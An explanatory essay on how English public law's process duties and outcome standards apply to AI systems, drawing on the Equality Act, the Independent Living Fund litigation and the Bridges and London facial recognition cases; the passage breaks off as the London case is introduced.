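# Procedural duties and outcome standards as ways to bind AI systems in law

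## Process duties, outcome standards and what a court reviews

Procedural duties and outcome standards are two ways the law can bind the people and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A procedural duty (or process duty) requires a company or public body to take certain steps, such as considering a risk, running a test, consulting the people affected or keeping a record. It complies by taking those steps, whatever it then decides. An outcome standard applies only to the result. If a welfare agency demands money that a person does not owe, it breaches such a standard even if it took great care. A mixed duty falls between the two, because it sets a result to aim for but requires only reasonable effort towards it.

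All of these exist outside computing. A council that must consult residents before closing a library has a process duty. It can hear every objection and still close the library. A speed limit is an outcome standard, so a driver doing 40 in a 30 zone has broken it even if she checked her speed often. The duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, in section 20 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, is mixed. Where a physical feature puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, a business must take reasonable steps to prevent this. A shop with stairs at its door may have to buy a ramp, but it probably does not have to rebuild its front.

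### Judicial review in England

The main way to challenge a public body in England is judicial review, in which a High Court judge checks whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025), most disputes of fact are for the decision-maker to settle, and the judge does not make the decision in its place. Evidence comes almost entirely in writing, and judges allow cross-examination only exceptionally. If the documents conflict and the judge cannot resolve a fact that matters, the side that had to prove it loses the point. Public bodies also owe the court a duty of candour, meaning openness about the relevant facts. According to Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, the guide applies this duty from the reply to the first warning letter onwards.

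A claimant who wins may get a quashing order, which sets the decision aside as if it had never had legal force. The judge then normally sends the matter back to the same body for a new decision. Judges can substitute their own decision only for one that a court or tribunal made, and only where a single answer was possible. In claims begun since 14 July 2022, they can also postpone a quashing order, so that a service whose sudden end would do harm can continue while the body corrects the fault. A milder remedy is a declaration, which states how the law applies. Nobody can enforce a declaration, though the courts expect public bodies to comply. To get money, the claimant needs a legal basis beyond the unlawful conduct itself, such as false imprisonment or a right to repayment of money unlawfully demanded.

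### The duty of inquiry

A decision can be unlawful because the official who made it knew too little. The rule comes from the House of Lords case *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, reported in 1977. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". The test is lenient. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) explains that the public body chooses how to inquire and how thoroughly. A judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, which lawyers call the *Wednesbury* standard.

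Claimants do win on this ground. Birmingham's council lost in 2021 after it moved to take over a property by compulsory purchase without inspecting the inside. Lambeth's council lost in 2022 after it housed a homeless family outside the borough. There was no record that anyone had looked into how changing schools would affect the children, and the judge inferred that nobody had.

An authority that buys scoring software without asking how it treats different groups is open to the same argument. Tomlinson and colleagues contend that the duty also covers a decision not to collect data across a whole service, which is what most AI complaints would be about. Their own example shows that such claims are hard to win. In 2021, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants argued that the Home Office had gathered too little data on a cut-off date for one class of immigration applications. The judge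 accepted that a duty of inquiry existed, but described the test as "necessarily high" and refused permission for the case to proceed.

### When the result would have been the same

A claimant can prove unlawful conduct and still be refused relief. Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added through the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, the High Court must refuse relief if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been "substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. The judge can still grant relief by certifying that there are reasons of "exceptional public interest" for doing so. Previously, judges could refuse relief only if the result would inevitably have been the same, and even then they had discretion to grant it.

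Recent decisions on whether to refuse relief have gone both ways, as Green and Rowlands (2026) show in *Making a difference*, a set of barristers' slides. In 2026 a judge held that the London borough of Bromley should have consulted the users of an adult education centre before closing it, but refused relief because the council had budget and housing reasons that nothing the users said could have displaced. In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered a claim against the Isle of Wight's council, which had failed to publish its agreement with the developer of 473 houses. The court could not tell whether public comment would have changed the developer's payment, and that uncertainty was enough for the claim to survive. In *Hippolyte*, also in 2025, the Home Secretary had overlooked a discretion and filed no evidence of what she would have done had she considered it. The Court of Appeal held that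 the trial judge should not have guessed. According to Jackson's *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, this was the first time an appeal court had reversed a refusal of relief under the section.

The argument for the rule is that it avoids quashing decisions when doing so would be, as Lord Justice Coulson wrote in a 2020 case, "a waste of time and public money". *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference*, an article on the 2015 change, attacks the rule on grounds of political morality, arguing that its strongest defence depends on a narrow view of fair procedure as only a means to an end. Someone who thinks the duty to give the users of the Bromley centre a hearing mattered in its own right will think they lost something even though the centre was always going to close.

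### Two sections of the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 contains both a process duty and an outcome standard on the same subject.

| | Section 149: public sector equality duty | Section 19: indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Public authorities, and anyone else exercising public functions | Anyone engaged in an activity the Act covers, such as employment, services, education or premises |
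| Central words | The body must have "due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination, harassment and victimisation, "advance equality of opportunity" and "foster good relations" | Nobody may apply "a provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group "at a particular disadvantage", unless it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim" |
| What breaks it | Deciding without proper consideration of those needs | A disadvantage that the defendant cannot justify, intended or not |
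| What a judge examines | What the decision-maker knew and weighed, and when | How each group fared, and the defendant's reasons |

Both sections cover age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. Section 149 also covers pregnancy and maternity, and section 19 also covers marriage and civil partnership.

Having "due regard" to something means giving it proper and informed consideration, but the decision-maker decides how much weight it gets. McColgan (2015), in *Litigating the Public Sector Equality Duty*, traces this reading to *Baker*, a 2008 case on an earlier version of the duty. Lord Justice Dyson held there that the duty was not "a duty to achieve a result". Judges have since added principles on timing, rigour and record-keeping, but none requires an equal outcome.

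A breach can leave claimants without a remedy, as in the Court of Appeal's *Coulthard v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2025), which concerned the ban on XL Bully dogs. Before the ban, officials wrote only a few lines saying they knew of no evidence that people with protected characteristics owned these dogs disproportionately. The High Court held that this fell short of section 149. In May 2024, months after possession without an exemption became a crime, the department completed a full assessment. It acknowledged that requiring an exempted dog to be kept at one address could make it harder for an owner to flee domestic violence, but concluded that the rule was proportionate. Because that assessment satisfied the duty and the ban stayed the same, the judge found that an earlier assessment would have changed nothing, so section 31(2A) barred any relief. The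 Court of Appeal agreed, and the order only recorded the breach. In 2008, before section 31(2A) existed, the Court of Appeal had quashed rules on the physical restraint of children in custody because ministers had made them without a race equality assessment.

### The section 19 test, step by step

Suppose that a council uses a program to score 5,000 benefit claims for signs of overpayment, and stops payment on any claim it flags until an official has checked it. Disabled people made 1,000 of the claims and other people made 4,000. The program flags 180 claims from disabled people and 480 from the rest. (All the figures are invented.)

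The claimant, a disabled woman whose payments stopped, first identifies the "provision, criterion or practice", which here is the scoring rule the council applies to everybody. Second, she shows that the rule puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage, since the program flagged 18% of disabled claimants and 12% of the others. Third, she shows that she suffered this disadvantage herself when her payments stopped. The council must then justify the rule. Recovering overpayments is a legitimate aim, so the argument will probably be about whether the rule is a proportionate way to pursue it. If the program could find nearly as many overpayments without one item of data, and with a smaller gap between the groups, the council will have difficulty showing that the rule is proportionate.

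She need not explain why the program flags disabled people more often. This follows from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), in which 49 Home Office staff challenged a promotion test. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The likelihood that either gap was due to chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew the cause, and Lady Hale held that the Act does not require claimants to find it. They must connect the test to the disadvantage, and can use statistics to do so. The employer may answer that a particular person failed because he did not prepare or arrived late, or that the test was justified.

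Neglecting the process duty can weaken that last defence. In *Elias*, a 2005 case that McColgan discusses, the Ministry of Defence excluded British subjects without a birth link to the United Kingdom from a compensation scheme for wartime prisoners of Japan. The Ministry had not considered that the rule might discriminate, and the judge held that this made the rule harder to justify afterwards.

### False positive rates and thresholds

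The share of claims that the program flags includes both people it was right to flag and people it was wrong to flag. Suppose that one claim in five in each group really contained an overpayment. That leaves 800 disabled people and 3,200 others whose claims were in order. If the program wrongly flagged 80 people in each group, its false positive rate, the share of people with correct claims whom it flags, would be 10% for disabled claimants (80 out of 800) and 2.5% for the others (80 out of 3,200). Among people whose claims were in order, disabled claimants would therefore be four times as likely to be flagged, compared with one and a half times as likely among all claimants (18% against 12%).

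Both rates depend on the threshold, the score at which the program raises a flag. Say the council set it at 70 out of 100, where the program found 500 of the 1,000 real overpayments. At 85, the same software might wrongly flag 24 disabled people (3%) and 32 others (1%), but find only 300 overpayments. A judge can therefore learn little from a test at one threshold about how the system performs at another, and an official can change the threshold in an afternoon.

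### Systems that a court cannot see into, or that have changed

A system is opaque when the user, the affected person or the court cannot inspect how it works, because the supplier keeps this secret or because it is too complex to follow. The judge can see that the program flagged a claim but not why, and written evidence from officials will not help if they do not know either. The duty of candour obliges a public body to be open about what it knows, which may be very little.

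Which party the gap harms depends on who has the burden of proof. In judicial review the claimant must show that the conduct was unlawful, so missing facts will often count against her, although a judge may infer from the lack of any record that the authority made no inquiry, as happened to Lambeth. Under section 19 the missing explanation is more likely to hurt the defendant, because once the figures show a disadvantage, the council has to justify a rule that it may be unable to explain. But the claimant first needs those figures. In *Essop* they came from a report that the Home Office had commissioned, whereas a person with only a letter about her own benefit cannot work out a false positive rate for a group.

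Frequent changes to an AI system can also make it harder to challenge in court. Suppliers update models, officials move thresholds, and a case can take a year or more to reach judgment, by which time the system in dispute may no longer be in use. The judge may then refuse a remedy because it would serve no practical purpose. Process duties are also harder to enforce against a changing system because they attach to decisions. In *RAMFEL*, a 2026 case on the Home Office's failure to give certain migrants proof of their status, the claimants complained of a continuing state of affairs. The Court of Appeal held that the duty to consider children's welfare was a process duty, and that the claimants should have identified a specific decision that breached it. If a supplier adjusts a program every few weeks, the only obvious decision to identify may be the original one to buy it.

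The duty to have due regard continues after that first decision, as Tomlinson and colleagues point out, so an authority cannot discharge it once and for all. But section 31(2A) gives a public body a reason to test late. If it failed to check the old version for bias, it can test the new one and argue, as the government did in *Coulthard*, that proper consideration would have led to the same decision. The analogy with *Coulthard* is weaker than it seems because the dog ban stayed the same between the two assessments, while a retrained model has changed. An outcome standard works better when a program is replaced, because the woman whose payments stopped can still compare how the old program treated the two groups, if the council kept its records.

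## The Independent Living Fund: a process win and the same decision again

The dispute over the Independent Living Fund, though not about software, shows what a claimant gets by winning on the equality duty. In November 2013 the Court of Appeal quashed the government's decision to close the fund. In March 2014 a different minister, with better briefing papers, made the same decision, and that December the High Court let it stand.

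### The first decision

The fund began in 1988. The Department for Work and Pensions paid for it, and trustees made payments from it to about 18,000 severely disabled people, mostly to employ personal assistants. This helped users live in their own homes, study or hold jobs. In the judgment in the second challenge, *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors, R (on the application of)*, Mrs Justice Andrews (2014) quotes officials' figures that packages ranged from about £90 to £800 a week and averaged £320.

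In December 2012 Esther McVey, then Minister for Disabled People, decided to close the fund in 2015 and pass the money to local authorities in England and the devolved governments in Scotland and Wales. The bodies representing English councils and their social care directors had told the department that users' budgets would generally fall after the transfer. Five users, including Stuart Bracking, sought judicial review. They lost in the High Court and appealed.

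The users' complaint that the government had consulted badly failed in both courts, since they had clearly been able to say what they feared. The government went wrong in how it handled their replies. All three appeal judges found no evidence that anybody had told McVey what section 149 required of her, in particular that she had to consider the need to advance equality of opportunity. Two of them also held that her papers had not properly conveyed how serious the effect on the fund's users could be, including the threat to their ability to live independently. Officials had not shown her the councils' warning about lower budgets.

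Lord Justice Elias disagreed on this second point. He called the department's impact assessment "Panglossian", but he thought that a Minister for Disabled People who had met many of the affected groups must have known what the fund did for them. His colleagues would not infer that without documents. The outcome therefore depended on the briefing papers, which a judge can read without expertise in social care.

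### The principles and where they came from

In *Bracking*, Lord Justice McCombe drew together the rules from about a dozen earlier cases, and later courts have used his summary as the standard statement of the duty. Much of it comes from *Brown* (2008), in which the Divisional Court rejected a challenge to post office closures, and *Hurley and Moore* (2012), in which two students challenged the rise in university tuition fees.

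| What the decision-maker must do | Source |
|---|---|
| Know that the duty exists, and attend to its specific terms and not just to equality in general | *Brown*; *Meany* (2009) |
| Consider it before and while deciding, not as a "rearguard action" afterwards | *Brown*; *Kaur and Shah* (2008) |
| Consider it "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind" | *Brown* |
| Do so personally, because the duty is non-delegable and a minister does not automatically know what officials know | *Brown*; *National Association of Health Stores* (2005) |
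| Go on considering it, because the duty is a continuing one | *Brown* |
| Keep a record, as good practice and as evidence | *Brown*; *BAPIO* (2007) |
| Get rigorous advice from officials, who must not simply say what the minister wants to hear | *Domb* (2009) |
| Acquire relevant information that is missing, which may mean consulting again | *Hurley and Moore*, building on *Brown* and *Tameside* |

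A court later applied the last of these to a police force's facial recognition software.

*Hurley and Moore* also limits all the others. The claimants argued that judges should decide whether a minister had given equality enough weight. Lord Justice Elias rejected this, because judges would then be reviewing the merits of almost every public decision. The court checks that the minister understood the policy's likely effect on equality and why it mattered. The minister then decides how much weight to give that effect, and may adopt a policy while accepting that it will seriously harm disabled people, subject only to the *Wednesbury* standard of reasonableness.

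Parts of McCombe's judgment seem to require more. He wrote that Parliament wanted equality "at the centre of formulation of policy", alongside other pressing concerns of whatever size. In a 2016 case, Mrs Justice Laing held that this could not mean giving equality the same weight as those concerns. The Legal Action Group, a legal charity, discusses the case in its chapter on the duty.

### The second decision

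Mike Penning had replaced McVey a month before the appeal judgment. His officials reread the consultation responses, and Mary Hipkin, the civil servant in charge, decided to show him users' own words because they "pulled no punches". One user expected to be "a prisoner in my own home". Officials told Penning in their submission that most users would probably face reductions or changes to their funding, and his private office marked the passages he had to consider.

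The record Andrews sets out shows that the minister, Penning, took trouble over the decision. He repeatedly raised the risk that councils would spend the money on something else, and asked whether the government could ring-fence it, meaning require them to spend it on former users of the fund. The Treasury was opposed, and he could not bind Scotland or Wales. In January 2014 his office asked for a pause because he kept reading in his papers that evidence on the effects was lacking. He proposed a pilot in which a few users would move to council support early. Officials answered that it could not start before April 2015, since the government had promised payments until then, and that results from a few areas would reveal little about the rest. He dropped the idea, and on 6 March 2014 he announced that the fund would close on 30 June 2015, without ring-fencing. He acknowledged that many users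 expected to lose their independence.

### Why *Aspinall* failed

The claimants, who had also taken part in the first case, dropped two of the original complaints. They accepted that Penning knew his legal duty and knew how grave the consequences could be for individuals. They argued that he did not know the scale, such as whether 18 people would have to move into residential care or 18,000. They listed eight inquiries he could have made, such as asking councils how they would spend the money or looking at disabled people who could not join the fund because it stopped taking applicants in 2010.

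The government's lawyers replied that a minister needed only a reasonable belief that he had enough information. Andrews rejected this because it would protect a minister who was reasonably mistaken. She held that the court decides whether the information was adequate, but found that it was. Penning had to understand that the harm would be serious and would affect a substantial number of people, but he did not need to know how many. She thought he would have learned little from the extra inquiries. When members of the public asked councils similar questions in autumn 2014, about 110 answered. Roughly 20 planned to ring-fence the money in some form, a similar number did not, and about 70 had not decided.

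Her reasoning follows from the earlier cases, but it helps a government that decides early. Nobody could predict what councils would do, partly because the minister had decided to leave it to them, and the harder the effects were to predict, the less he had to find out. The claimants could not avoid this problem by attacking the decision itself, because they had not argued that closure was irrational and both sides agreed that the claim had to fail if Penning had complied with section 149.

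The 2013 victory delayed the fund's closure by three months, from 31 March to 30 June 2015, and made the minister face what he was doing. It did not protect any user's payments. If section 31(2A) had existed in 2013, the department could have tried to argue that a properly briefed minister would very probably have closed the fund anyway. After the closure, any cut to a user's care would come from one of about 210 local authorities, each with its own equality duty, so a user who lost out would have to bring a separate claim.

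### Useful, weak or both

The Discrimination Law Association (2014) called *Bracking* a "major victory" in March 2014, the same month Penning again decided to close the fund. Lawyers had reason to be pleased, because McColgan recounts that the original race equality duty of 1976 never supported a successful judicial review. Even after Parliament strengthened it in 2000, only 42.4% of local authorities had carried out any race equality impact assessment by 2006. *Elias*, the case on wartime prisoners, changed that, and she regards the duty since then as an extremely valuable tool for public lawyers. Her cases also show that a finding of breach may not change the outcome. In *BAPIO*, the Home Office broke the duty by changing the rules for foreign doctors training in Britain, but the judge left the change in place because officials had since done the assessment.

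Defenders of the duty make a modest claim for what such wins achieve. The Legal Action Group describes it as a "restraining influence, or ever-present conscience", which allows budget cuts but ought to lead to modified or even reversed decisions in some cases. Penning's papers support the idea that the duty acts as a conscience. He knew far more than McVey could be shown to have known, and he tested his officials' advice. At one meeting, Hipkin corrected his belief that some users had already moved to council support. But the decision stayed the same, so evidence that the duty changes outcomes has to come from other cases.

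### The proposal to abolish the duty

On 9 June 2026 Kemi Badenoch, leader of the opposition Conservative Party, promised to repeal the duty "in its entirety". She called it "subjective with no clear rules" and a "minefield", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Conservatives would scrap Public Sector Equality Duty, says Badenoch* (2026). Andrew Dinsmore made the legal case for repeal in the Conservative Party's *The Fairness and Meritocracy Commission*, advice he wrote for its leadership.

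Dinsmore argues that public bodies cannot tell in advance whether the duty binds them, what it requires or what a court will do about a breach. The Equality Act lists nearly 200 bodies and categories of body, and also covers anyone who exercises public functions. Bodies therefore act cautiously. In 2025 a judge found that Northumbria's chief constable had wrongly thought the duty obliged her to let officers march in a Pride parade. Dinsmore also says the duty is unnecessary, because the rest of the Act already protects people against discrimination and ordinary judicial review already covers bad procedure.

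The complaint about clarity is a good one, and judges have come close to conceding it. In the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Hotak*, Lord Neuberger agreed that "appropriate in all the circumstances" was not a particularly helpful guide to how much regard is due, but he did not think it possible to be more precise.

The evidence on litigation is thinner. Dinsmore reviewed 70 cases from a publisher's list of about 100 significant ones, and found that most claimants were individuals and many cases concerned budgets, housing or education. He warns against generalising from this sample. A list of significant cases cannot show what share of decisions are challenged in court, so it does not establish the "tidal wave" of challenges he describes.

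He also argues that the duty is procedural only in theory, since a body that has lost once will probably change its decision to appease the claimant. This is an inference. In the same passage he cites *Bracking* as an example of claimants who wanted a decision quashed, but he does not mention that the government then made the same decision again.

The same case is a test of whether ordinary judicial review would fill the gap if section 149 were repealed. All three appeal judges found that nobody had directed McVey to the statutory needs, and that finding would have had no basis without section 149. Ordinary law requires a minister to consider what a statute makes relevant and whatever is too obviously important to ignore, and effects on equality would often be neither. The second finding, on missing information, might have survived as a *Tameside* claim. Andrews held that under section 149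 the court itself judges whether the information was adequate, which is stricter than *Tameside*. But the Legal Action Group and Dinsmore both read the case law as leaving the extent of inquiry to the authority unless it acts irrationally. If they are right, repeal would change little about how much a body must find out once it considers equality. It would still remove the general obligation to consider equality, and to do so before deciding.

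Supporters of repeal include the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. In *Scrapping Public Sector Equality Duty would be welcome* (2026), it complains of box-ticking and of a court case that stopped a former pub from being converted into homes because the council had not considered the duty. Hoddinott and Rowland, writing for the Institute for Government in *Scrapping the Public Sector Equality Duty won't create the change Badenoch wants*, argue that repeal would bring neither cultural change nor better services. Jarvis (2026), in *TUC general secretary accuses Tories of wanting to 'legalise discrimination'*, reports that the head of the Trades Union Congress went further and accused Badenoch of wanting to "legalise discrimination". That misdescribes the proposal, which would leave the bans on direct and indirect discrimination in place. According to The Week's *Equality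 guidelines* (2026), Badenoch called the Act a valuable "shield" against discrimination.

The proposal is still an opposition promise, and section 149 remains in force. Joy Morrissey, a Conservative MP, has introduced a private member's bill to repeal the section, the *Public Sector Equality Duty (Repeal) Bill* (2026), but such bills rarely become law without government support. The Labour government has told MPs that it will "uphold and protect" the Equality Act, according to a committee transcript published by the UK Parliament. *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR* (Self, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 Badenoch was still setting conditions for her party's candidates at the next general election. The Week expects both her party and Nigel Farage's Reform UK to campaign against such equality rules, so the duty's future probably depends on who wins.

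## Live facial recognition in court: South Wales in 2020 and London in 2026

The Court of Appeal applied the *Bracking* principles to an AI system in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged his local police force's use of live facial recognition. The software compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. Bridges won on three of his five grounds. One was the equality duty, which the force had breached by never checking whether its software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities. In 2026 two claimants challenged the same kind of system in London without relying on the equality duty, and lost.

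### The system in South Wales

South Wales Police led the national trials of live facial recognition and used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Officers fixed cameras to vans or poles at large public events. The software, NeoFace Watch from the company NEC, turned each face into a set of measurements and compared them with those of people on a watchlist, which usually had 400 to 800 names. It gave each pair of faces a similarity score and raised an alert if the score passed a threshold, which the manufacturer generally suggests but the police can change.

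An officer then compared the two pictures, and colleagues nearby approached the person only if that officer agreed with the match. If there was no match, the system deleted the face data at once. It may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

Bridges believed that the cameras had scanned him twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. On the first occasion the software raised ten alerts, of which eight were correct, and police made two arrests. The system deleted the biometric data of anyone it did not match to a watchlist, so nobody could check whether it had scanned Bridges. If the force had not accepted his word, he might have struggled to show that the system had affected him.

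The High Court rejected his whole claim in 2019. He appealed on five grounds.

| Ground | What Bridges argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal basis | The rules on using the system were too vague to justify interfering with private life | Won |
| 2. Proportionality | The intrusion outweighed the benefit on the two days in question | Lost |
| 3. Data protection impact assessment | The force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights | Won |
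| 4. Policy document | The force's policy on sensitive data lacked required detail | Lost; both deployments came before the Act that required the document |
| 5. Equality duty | The force had not had due regard to the risk of discrimination | Won |

### Too much left to individual officers

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the state may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". A police force's published policies can count as law for this purpose if they are clear enough to stop officers acting on whim.

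The South Wales documents did not clearly limit who could be on a watchlist or where the police could use the cameras. One said that a watchlist could include "other persons where intelligence is required", which in the judges' view could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another left that category out. The force's standard procedure told officers to consider the size of the list and the quality of the pictures, which does not settle who belongs on it. The documents described only where the police had already used the cameras, such as concerts and indoor arenas. The judges held that this left too much to individual officers, but did not write the missing rules themselves.

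The procedure also set a limit of one false alert per 1,000, the closest thing to an outcome standard in the case. The limit applied to the crowd as a whole, so the force could have met it even if every false alert had involved people from one ethnic group.

The judges did not need to decide proportionality, but said they would have ruled against Bridges on that point. They considered the effect on him negligible, and said it "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". On this reasoning, a very small intrusion weighs no more when it affects half a million people. They accepted that the balance might include everybody affected if someone challenged a general policy, but Bridges had complained about what happened to him on two days.

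### The impact assessment

Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires a body to assess in advance how its use of personal data could harm people's rights, and how it will deal with the risks. In its assessment, South Wales Police described the system, recognised that people might find it intrusive and said openly that the force meant to scan as many faces as possible. The force also concluded that the system would comply with Article 8. The judges had just decided that it did not, so they held that the assessment had inevitably failed.

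The force breached a process duty in an unusual way. It had carried out the assessment but reached the wrong legal answer, and two High Court judges had since accepted that answer. A rule like this makes it harder to satisfy section 64 with a well-formatted document that gets the main question wrong. But officials cannot be sure they have complied until a court has ruled on the law, which is a complaint people more often make about outcome standards.

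The ruling did not establish that an assessment must cover bias. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had complained that the assessment in this case ignored race and sex, but the judges held that the complaint fell outside the ground of appeal.

### The equality duty and a question nobody had asked

Bridges complained that the force had never found out whether its software produced more false matches for women and for people from ethnic minorities, and he pointed to scientific evidence that facial recognition can do so. He did not allege that the software was biased or claim indirect discrimination. The force carried out one equality assessment, in April 2017, which he criticised for considering only direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of race or sex. By the time of the appeal, his lawyer was relying mainly on the duty being a continuing one, because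 the force had by then had three years to investigate, whatever it should have known in 2017.

The High Court had found "an air of unreality" in this argument because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal replied that this got the order wrong, since the duty exists so that an authority does not overlook information it ought to consider. If claimants had to prove bias first, they would need evidence that only the authority could gather.

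Both sides agreed that section 149 imposes a duty of process and not of outcome. The judges said such a duty still matters because good processes tend to produce better decisions, make public bodies answerable, and reassure people of every race and sex that somebody has considered their interests. Reassurance had particular importance in policing, where the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, had found institutional racism. Parliament strengthened the race equality duty in 2000 after that inquiry. The claim about better decisions is a prediction, and a better-informed minister may still decide the same thing, as happened with the closure of the Independent Living Fund.

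The judges said the duty requires an authority only to take reasonable steps to find out what it does not know, and "does not require the impossible". Andrews held something close to this in *Aspinall*, where the government won because nobody could predict what councils would do. Software is easier to investigate, since anybody with suitable photographs can run a program on them and count the errors. A duty to make reasonable inquiries may therefore require more of a public body that buys software than of one that closes a fund.

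### What the police statistics could not show

The force's evidence on bias came from a constable, Dominic Edgell, who reviewed a year of alerts up to June 2018. The software had raised 290, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. He classed 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the false ones as white north European, and concluded that he had seen no bias.

The figures cannot support that conclusion. To calculate a false positive rate for each group, Edgell needed to know how many people from each group had walked past the cameras, but the system had deleted that information. If the crowd had numbered 100,000 (an invented figure), the percentages would imply about 205 false alerts for white people and 3 for everybody else.

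| | If the crowd was 99.5% white | If the crowd was 95% white |
|---|---|---|
| White people scanned | 99,500 | 95,000 |
| False alerts among them | 205 (0.21%) | 205 (0.22%) |
| Other people scanned | 500 | 5,000 |
| False alerts among them | 3 (0.60%) | 3 (0.06%) |
| Who is more likely to be wrongly flagged | Other people, by 2.9 times | White people, by 3.6 times |

The same 208 alerts point to bias against minorities in one crowd and against white people in the other. The false-alert rates would be equal if the crowd were about 98.6% white. Counting the crowd by race might not have settled the matter either, because only three of the false alerts were for people who weren't white. If the crowd was 99.5% white and the software treated everyone alike, chance alone would produce three or more false alerts among the other 500 people about one time in eleven.

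About 96% of people in Wales were white at the 2011 census, so the right-hand column may be more accurate. Even so, that would not show that the software is unbiased, since false alerts also depend on who is on the watchlist. If nearly everyone on it is white, a Black passer-by has few similar faces to be mistaken for, and the error rate for Black people could rise when the police use a different list.

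The figures for women have a similar weakness. Of the alerts about women, 82% were false, compared with 66% of those about men. Edgell explained that many of the false alerts matched passers-by with just two women on the watchlist, whose features were so generic that the supplier called them "lambs". But there may also have been fewer wanted women than wanted men in the crowd, which would raise the share of false alerts for women even if the software was unbiased.

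The force pointed out that it could not have known the make-up of the crowd, because it deleted the data to protect privacy. The judges agreed, and had called the deletion "crucial" when discussing Article 8. A force therefore cannot learn whether its system is biased just by watching it work, and has to test the software separately on people whose race and sex it knows.

### The officer's check and the supplier's secret

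Two other defences failed. The first was that the software never acted alone, because at least two people, one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone approached a member of the public. The High Court had called this an important failsafe. The appeal judges said that the duty concerns how an authority reaches its decision, so it could not be met by a safeguard in the resulting system. They added that people make mistakes too. English judges have long had to warn juries that honest witnesses can misidentify strangers.

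Another reason to doubt the failsafe is that it can leave disparities between groups in place. If the software wrongly flags one group three times as often as another, and officers catch nine in ten false alerts in both groups, they will stop far fewer innocent people, but the first group will still be three times as likely to be stopped by mistake.

The other defence relied on the supplier. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University and Bridges's expert, explained that facial recognition can become biased if the photographs it is trained on include too few people from some group. He could not say whether NEC's software was biased, because he had not seen its training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, responded that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive.

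The judges saw no need to choose between the two witnesses, because the force had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit and had never sought to satisfy itself about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification". The company's secrecy might be understandable, but the force still had to meet its own duty, which it could not delegate.

This may be the most useful part of the ruling for anyone dealing with an opaque system. The secrecy counted against the buyer, not the claimant, though the judges did not order NEC to disclose anything. A public body that cannot see inside a product must therefore test its outputs, have them tested independently, or buy from a supplier that will allow it. Jain wanted to know the make-up of the training data, but a buyer can measure error rates without knowing that.

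The judges also rejected the argument that the force was excused because it was only running a trial. They thought that, if anything, it was more important to gather the information before or during a trial. They concluded that the force had "not done all that they reasonably could".

### A declaration, and a test in 2023

Bridges had originally asked for damages as well, but by the end both sides agreed that a declaration was enough, and the judges adopted the force's wording. The declaration recorded the three breaches but did not ban facial recognition, order a test or set a maximum error rate. Both sides accepted that the police had the power to use the cameras. The judges only hoped that other forces would want to satisfy themselves "that everything reasonable which could be done had been done" to avoid bias.

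South Wales Police returned to regular use of live facial recognition in 2023, after the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had tested NEC's software on footage from real deployments. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) commissioned the tests, and the results appear in the later London judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched about 1 person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 names, and about 1 in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. According to a witness statement by Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of performance, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or sex.

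The result is much better evidence than Edgell's, but when errors are this rare, a test has few of them to compare and can miss a real difference between groups. The result also applies only to one version of the software at particular settings. Roberts had told the court in *Bridges* that NEC released a new version about once a year. If so, the laboratory tested a later version than the one Bridges complained about, and it is still unknown whether the version used in Cardiff was biased.

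The system has become more accurate. In Edgell's review 72% of alerts were false, while in London the figure was 2.1% between January and early September 2024, or one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. It then recorded no false alerts among 453 alerts in the last months of 2024, and 12 false alerts in roughly the first nine months of 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. Newer software and the higher threshold probably explain more of this than the court ruling does. Live use now produces too few errors to compare groups, so separate testing is even more necessary.

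### London's written policy

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was near London Bridge station in February 2024 when the software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted he was the man they wanted, but questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says the stop lasted over 20 minutes. Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, began a judicial review that May.

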